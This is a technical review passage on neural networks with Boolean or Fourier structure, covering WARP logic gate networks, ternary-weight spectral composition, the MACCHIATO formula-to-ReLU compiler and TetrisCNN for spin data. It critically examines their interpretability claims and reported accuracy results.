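Activation Spectroscopy searches a finished network for its important Fourier terms. A designer can instead choose the network's form in advance so that no search is needed. One way is to train the Fourier coefficients directly as the network's parameters. Another is to learn a logical formula first and then translate it into neurons.

### Fourier coefficients as parameters

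A logic gate network consists of gates that each read a few bits and output one bit. To classify an image, it divides its outputs into one group per class and picks the class whose group has the most true bits. It runs fast on digital hardware because it needs no multiplication. But gradient descent can't train it directly, since a gate can't change by a small amount.

The usual remedy is to train a smooth substitute and then round it to gates. Earlier differentiable logic gate networks use a weighted mixture of all possible gates as the substitute, so a gate with n inputs needs 2^(2ⁿ) weights. The WARP networks of Gerlach and colleagues store the gate's 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients instead.

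| Inputs per gate | Weights in a mixture of gates | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 |

Several other recent methods also need only 2ⁿ parameters, because they store one number for each row of the truth table. WARP is no smaller than these methods, so any advantage over them has to come from how well it trains.

During training, each gate sums its parities, weighted by the coefficients, and a sigmoid turns the sum into a probability that the output is true. The inputs can take any value between −1 and +1. In this form, an ordinary penalty on the squares of the parameters acts as a spectral regularizer.

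### Rounding one gate

Suppose training leaves a two-input gate with the total

0.3 + 0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂.

We round the gate by taking the sign of the total on each row of the truth table. The fourth column gives the gate's average output during training, on the same scale from −1 to +1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Total | Output in training | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 | 0.50 | +1 |
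| +1 | −1 | 1.3 | 0.57 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.64 | −1 |

The rounded gate is AND, with coefficients ½, ½, ½ and −½. The trained coefficients are closer to AND (squared distance 0.21) than to a gate that copies x₁ (0.51), even though the coefficient on x₁ is large.

Gerlach and colleagues prove that taking signs always gives the nearest gate. The squared coefficients of every Boolean function sum to 1, so the nearest gate is the one whose coefficients have the largest inner product with the trained ones. By Plancherel's identity, this inner product is the average over all rows of the total times the gate's output. That average is largest when the output has the same sign as the total on every row.

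A positive total makes the output true in the printed training formula but false in the printed rounding rule, so applying both as printed would turn every gate into its negation. The table follows the rounding rule.

The third row shows the method's main weakness. In training, the next layer receives 0.15 from this gate, but after rounding it receives +1. If the constant coefficient were −0.1 instead of 0.3, the third total would be −0.1 and the gate would round to a copy of x₁. Small changes in training can therefore greatly change the final circuit. The loss of accuracy from rounding is called the discretization gap.

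### What rounding costs in accuracy

Gerlach and colleagues tested WARP mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and report most results as learning curves. Plain training gave the best accuracy before rounding, but the gap between this and the accuracy after rounding grew as training continued, especially for gates with more inputs. Adding random noise to each total during training reduced the gap. Using the rounded gates in the forward pass and the smooth version only for the gradients removes the gap by construction.

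They also start every gate as a near-copy of one input, usually with a 95% probability of outputting that input's value. One Fourier coefficient starts at about 2.9 and the others at zero. This initialization lets signals and gradients pass through many layers before the gates have learned anything.

More inputs per gate didn't clearly improve accuracy. The networks with two, four and six inputs per gate had the same number of connections and reached similar accuracy, though the six-input network was slightly less accurate. It has a third as many gates as the two-input network but sixteen times as many coefficients in each, so it needed about five times as many parameters. Gerlach and colleagues note that they did not tune these networks for accuracy.

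In image filters that read 16 bits, they replaced a tree of fifteen two-input gates with a tree of five four-input gates. This reduced the parameters from 240 to 80 and slightly raised the final accuracy, but training converged more slowly. They attribute the slower convergence to the larger discretization gap, which they say currently keeps this design from scaling to deeper networks.

WARP's advantage was clearest in deep networks with larger gates. On CIFAR-10, one competing method failed completely with four or six inputs per gate, and another's accuracy dropped sharply, while WARP kept learning. A separate improvement was to learn the thresholds that turn real-valued inputs into bits. On JSC, a particle-physics data set, learned thresholds needed about 5 bits per feature to reach roughly 70% accuracy, while thresholds fixed from the data needed about 20.

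After rounding, a WARP network is an exact Boolean circuit, so anyone can list the truth table and spectrum of each gate. But a gate's spectrum describes how the gate depends on its direct inputs, not how the network's output depends on the pixels. Even the small CIFAR-10 network has 12,000 randomly connected gates per layer and takes thousands of bits as input, far too many to compute the exact spectrum of the whole network. Gerlach and colleagues describe networks of logical operations as interpretable, but their goal is fast inference, and they don't test whether people can understand the networks.

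### Weights of −1, 0 and +1

In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, Pavlov (2026) explicitly aims for readability. The method, Hierarchical Spectral Composition, also takes the sign of a weighted sum of parities, but each weight must be −1, 0 or +1.

Such weights are easy to print and store, but they are not Fourier coefficients, because many different sums have the same sign on every row. For three-bit majority, Pavlov gives

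sign(−1 + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃),

which is correct on all eight rows if zero counts as positive. The weight on x₁ is 0, although x₁ has a Fourier coefficient of ½, and the constant is −1, although majority has no constant term. Doubling the Fourier expansion would have given x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃, which uses only allowed weights and is never zero. Pavlov calls the representation transparent because a Fourier coefficient measures correlation with a parity. That is true of Fourier coefficients but not of these weights.

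To learn a gate, the method assigns a probability to each of the three possible values of each weight, then gradually concentrates the probability on one value. With two inputs, it learned AND, OR and "x₁ implies x₂" exactly within about 500 steps, and XOR in about 3,000.

Next, a routing matrix mixes the learned gates into new ones, and a learned sign can negate each result. After rounding, each new gate is one of the four learned gates or its negation, so this stage can produce only eight of the sixteen two-input functions. The other eight need their own weights. Pavlov starts the matrix near the correct routing, and it stayed there in all ten runs. Only three runs in ten succeeded from random starts. Training only the signs, with the routing fixed, worked just as well as training both, so the experiment is little evidence that the method can learn routing. Pavlov defends the starting point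 as a prior that helps optimization, not a leaked solution.

In a harder test, the router had to use XOR when a third bit was true and AND when it was false. Pavlov's soft routing reached 100% accuracy within 100 steps, while a router that always picks a single gate finished at 88.5%. The soft router spread its weight over more gates, with a sparsity score of 0.46 against 0.75 for the single-gate router, so it was somewhat less readable.

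Larger sizes appear in the paper too, but gradient descent did not produce those results.

| Task | How Pavlov obtained the result |
|---|---|
| Ten functions of 3 bits | Tried all 6,561 sets of weights; gradient descent averaged 76% accuracy |
| Ten functions of 4 bits | Transformed the known truth tables, rounded the coefficients and corrected errors by random search |
| Three families of functions of 16 bits | Estimated coefficients from samples; the best accuracy was 86%, on majority |
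| 28 bits | Timed the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform; no network |
| 64-bit adder | Assembled from three-input gates according to the standard design |

At four bits, Pavlov rounds coefficients one at a time, setting those smaller than 0.3 to zero, which can change the function. In the AND of four bits, the constant is 7/8 and every other coefficient has size 1/8, so rounding leaves only the constant and the gate always returns false. Rounding the total on each row, as WARP does, would recover AND exactly.

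Pavlov proved by exhaustive search that suitable weights exist for all 65,536 functions of four bits, and conjectured that they exist for any number of bits. A partial search found suitable weights for 79% of random five-bit functions and 41% of random six-bit functions. Pavlov attributes the failures to the search. The printed weights for AND and OR on three and four bits are swapped under the paper's stated convention that +1 means false.

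In the 16-bit experiments, requiring equal weights on all sets of the same size raised accuracy on majority from 72% to 86%. The paper reports this as a 38% gain, but that figure compares 86% with a Goldreich–Levin variant's 47%, which is worse than guessing. The variant does not split buckets, a step Pavlov leaves for future work, so its failure is weak evidence about the standard search.

In a journal version of the work, Pavlov argues that the composition of gates is transparent, as well as the coefficients, because mathematicians can analyze the form of the routing matrices. A reader can trace which gate feeds which, but the adder is understandable because people designed it. Pavlov doesn't show that a large circuit found by training would also be understandable.

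### Learning a formula and compiling it into neurons

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) presents MACCHIATO, an algorithm that builds a ReLU network without gradient descent. It learns a formula from some of the rows of a truth table and then converts the formula into a network. It starts with a formula that is always false and repeats four steps.

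1. Find the residual, which is the XOR of the target and the current formula. It is true on the rows that the formula gets wrong.
2. Estimate each input's influence on the residual from pairs of examples that differ only in that input.
3. Keep the K most influential inputs. For each setting of these inputs, take a majority vote of the residual over the matching examples.
4. Find a short OR of ANDs that agrees with the votes, using a standard program called Espresso, and XOR it with the current formula.

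The conversion uses a few neurons per gate. False is encoded as 0 and true as 1, so the sum s of a gate's inputs is the number that are true. The OR of the inputs is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), the AND of r inputs is ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r), and the XOR of two inputs is ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1). The complete network has five layers after the input.

The certificate guarantees that the network and the formula agree on every Boolean input, and it identifies the group of neurons that computes each gate. It doesn't assign a meaning to every neuron or guarantee that the formula matches the target, and further training can invalidate the certificate.

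A separate theorem bounds the share of wrong rows by roughly √(m·2^S/T) for m stages and T examples, up to a constant and logarithmic terms. It makes four main assumptions:

- The influence estimates are accurate at every stage.
- A clear gap separates the influences of the selected inputs from the others.
- The residual at every stage depends only on the selected inputs, of which there are at most S, and S is at most K.
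- Each stage uses fresh examples.

The third assumption is very restrictive. The first residual is the target itself, so the theorem covers only targets that depend on at most K inputs. A single stage could in principle learn those targets. Ghoukasian and Kratsios also have a result that allows some approximation error.

They tested the algorithm on random functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, with up to 20 stages. They compared it with Espresso applied once to all the inputs, and with ReLU networks of matching size trained by gradient descent. The table shows five of their eleven settings.

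| Inputs | Relevant inputs | K | Examples | MACCHIATO | Espresso alone | Trained ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 1,000 | 84.2% | 96.5% | better than MACCHIATO |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 83.9% | 72.7% |
| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 100% | better than MACCHIATO |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 32,768 | 60.6% | 57.1% | worse than MACCHIATO |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | all 1,048,576 | 91.8% | over three hours | 100% |

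The best result is in the second row, the only one of the eleven settings where K is as large as the number of relevant inputs. In the last row, the algorithm is given the whole truth table and still gets 8% of it wrong, because each correction can use only six inputs.

The failure with 23 inputs has a different cause. Among 4,000 random strings of 23 bits, we can expect only about one pair that differs only in a given input, so the influence estimates are almost useless. But MACCHIATO took about one second in that setting, compared with almost ten minutes for Espresso alone.

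Ghoukasian and Kratsios chose AND, OR and XOR because these correspond to ordinary uses of "and" and "or", and left out majority as less natural in English. This choice can make formulas long. One threshold neuron computes the majority of nine bits, but writing it as an OR of ANDs takes 126 ANDs. The certificate doesn't limit the formula's length. With K = 6, a single stage may need 32 ANDs, and the final formula may combine twenty stages with XOR. They answer that the claim is deliberately modular, since the certificate explains what each module does and how the modules connect, but a person may still be unable to follow the whole formula.

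### Local parities in a network for spin data

Some parities already have a meaning in physics. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on measurements of atoms arranged in a grid, where each atom's spin is +1 or −1. The network applies small filters of different shapes at every position and averages each filter's output over the grid.

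A filter that covers two neighboring spins a and b computes some function of two bits, so its output is c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₁₂ab. Averaging over the grid turns this into

c₀ + (c₁ + c₂)·(average spin) + c₁₂·(average product of neighbors),

apart from small effects at the edges. Physicists call these averages spin correlators and can measure them directly. The same argument works for a filter of any shape and any number of neurons, with one term for each group of spins inside the filter. The coefficients are not parameters of the network, but a linear regression recovers them after training.

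Cybiński and colleagues keep the list short by penalizing the output of every filter, with a heavier penalty for larger filters. They used filters of up to 2×2 spins and trained the network to classify measurements as coming from before or after a transition. They had already located each transition with other machine-learning methods.

On the first data set, from an 8×8 grid, only the single-spin filter stayed active. The whole classifier reduces to checking whether the average spin is above 0.387, a rule that is 99.1% accurate. The rule also revealed that the network had detected the change in average spin when the atoms leave their initial, nearly uniform state, about 1.1 microseconds into the experiment. A high accuracy score would not have shown this. The transition to an alternating pattern of spins comes later, and none of the methods used to locate that transition had found it.

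The second data set, from a 6×7 grid, needed three filters, and accuracy was 93.5%. Here the outputs of the filters go into a small ordinary network, which is not readable. Cybiński and colleagues approximated its decision boundary by a quadratic formula that agrees with 99.84% of its answers:

0.68M² + 0.21M + N − 0.81D + 0.35 = 0.

M is the average spin measured along one axis. N and D are the average products of neighboring and diagonal pairs of spins, measured along another axis. In a perfect checkerboard, N is −1, D is +1 and M is near 0, so the left side is about −1.5. If N and D are both zero, the left side is at least 0.33, which is on the other side of the boundary.

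The term M² is closely related to the quantity physicists use to define this transition, but the network doesn't mainly rely on it, since a linear rule using only N and D reproduces about 96% of the answers. Cybiński and colleagues therefore caution that the formula shows what the network uses for its task, which may not be the most fundamental physical quantity and could even be an experimental error. They also found many networks with different internal terms and almost the same accuracy. The penalty selects a simple one, so a short formula is not evidence that the terms it leaves out are irrelevant to the physics.

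The method depends on small filters. A 3×3 filter has 400 possible correlators, which a regression can handle, but a 4×4 filter has 57,856. For correlations over longer distances, the network can be used to find the scale that matters but not the exact terms.
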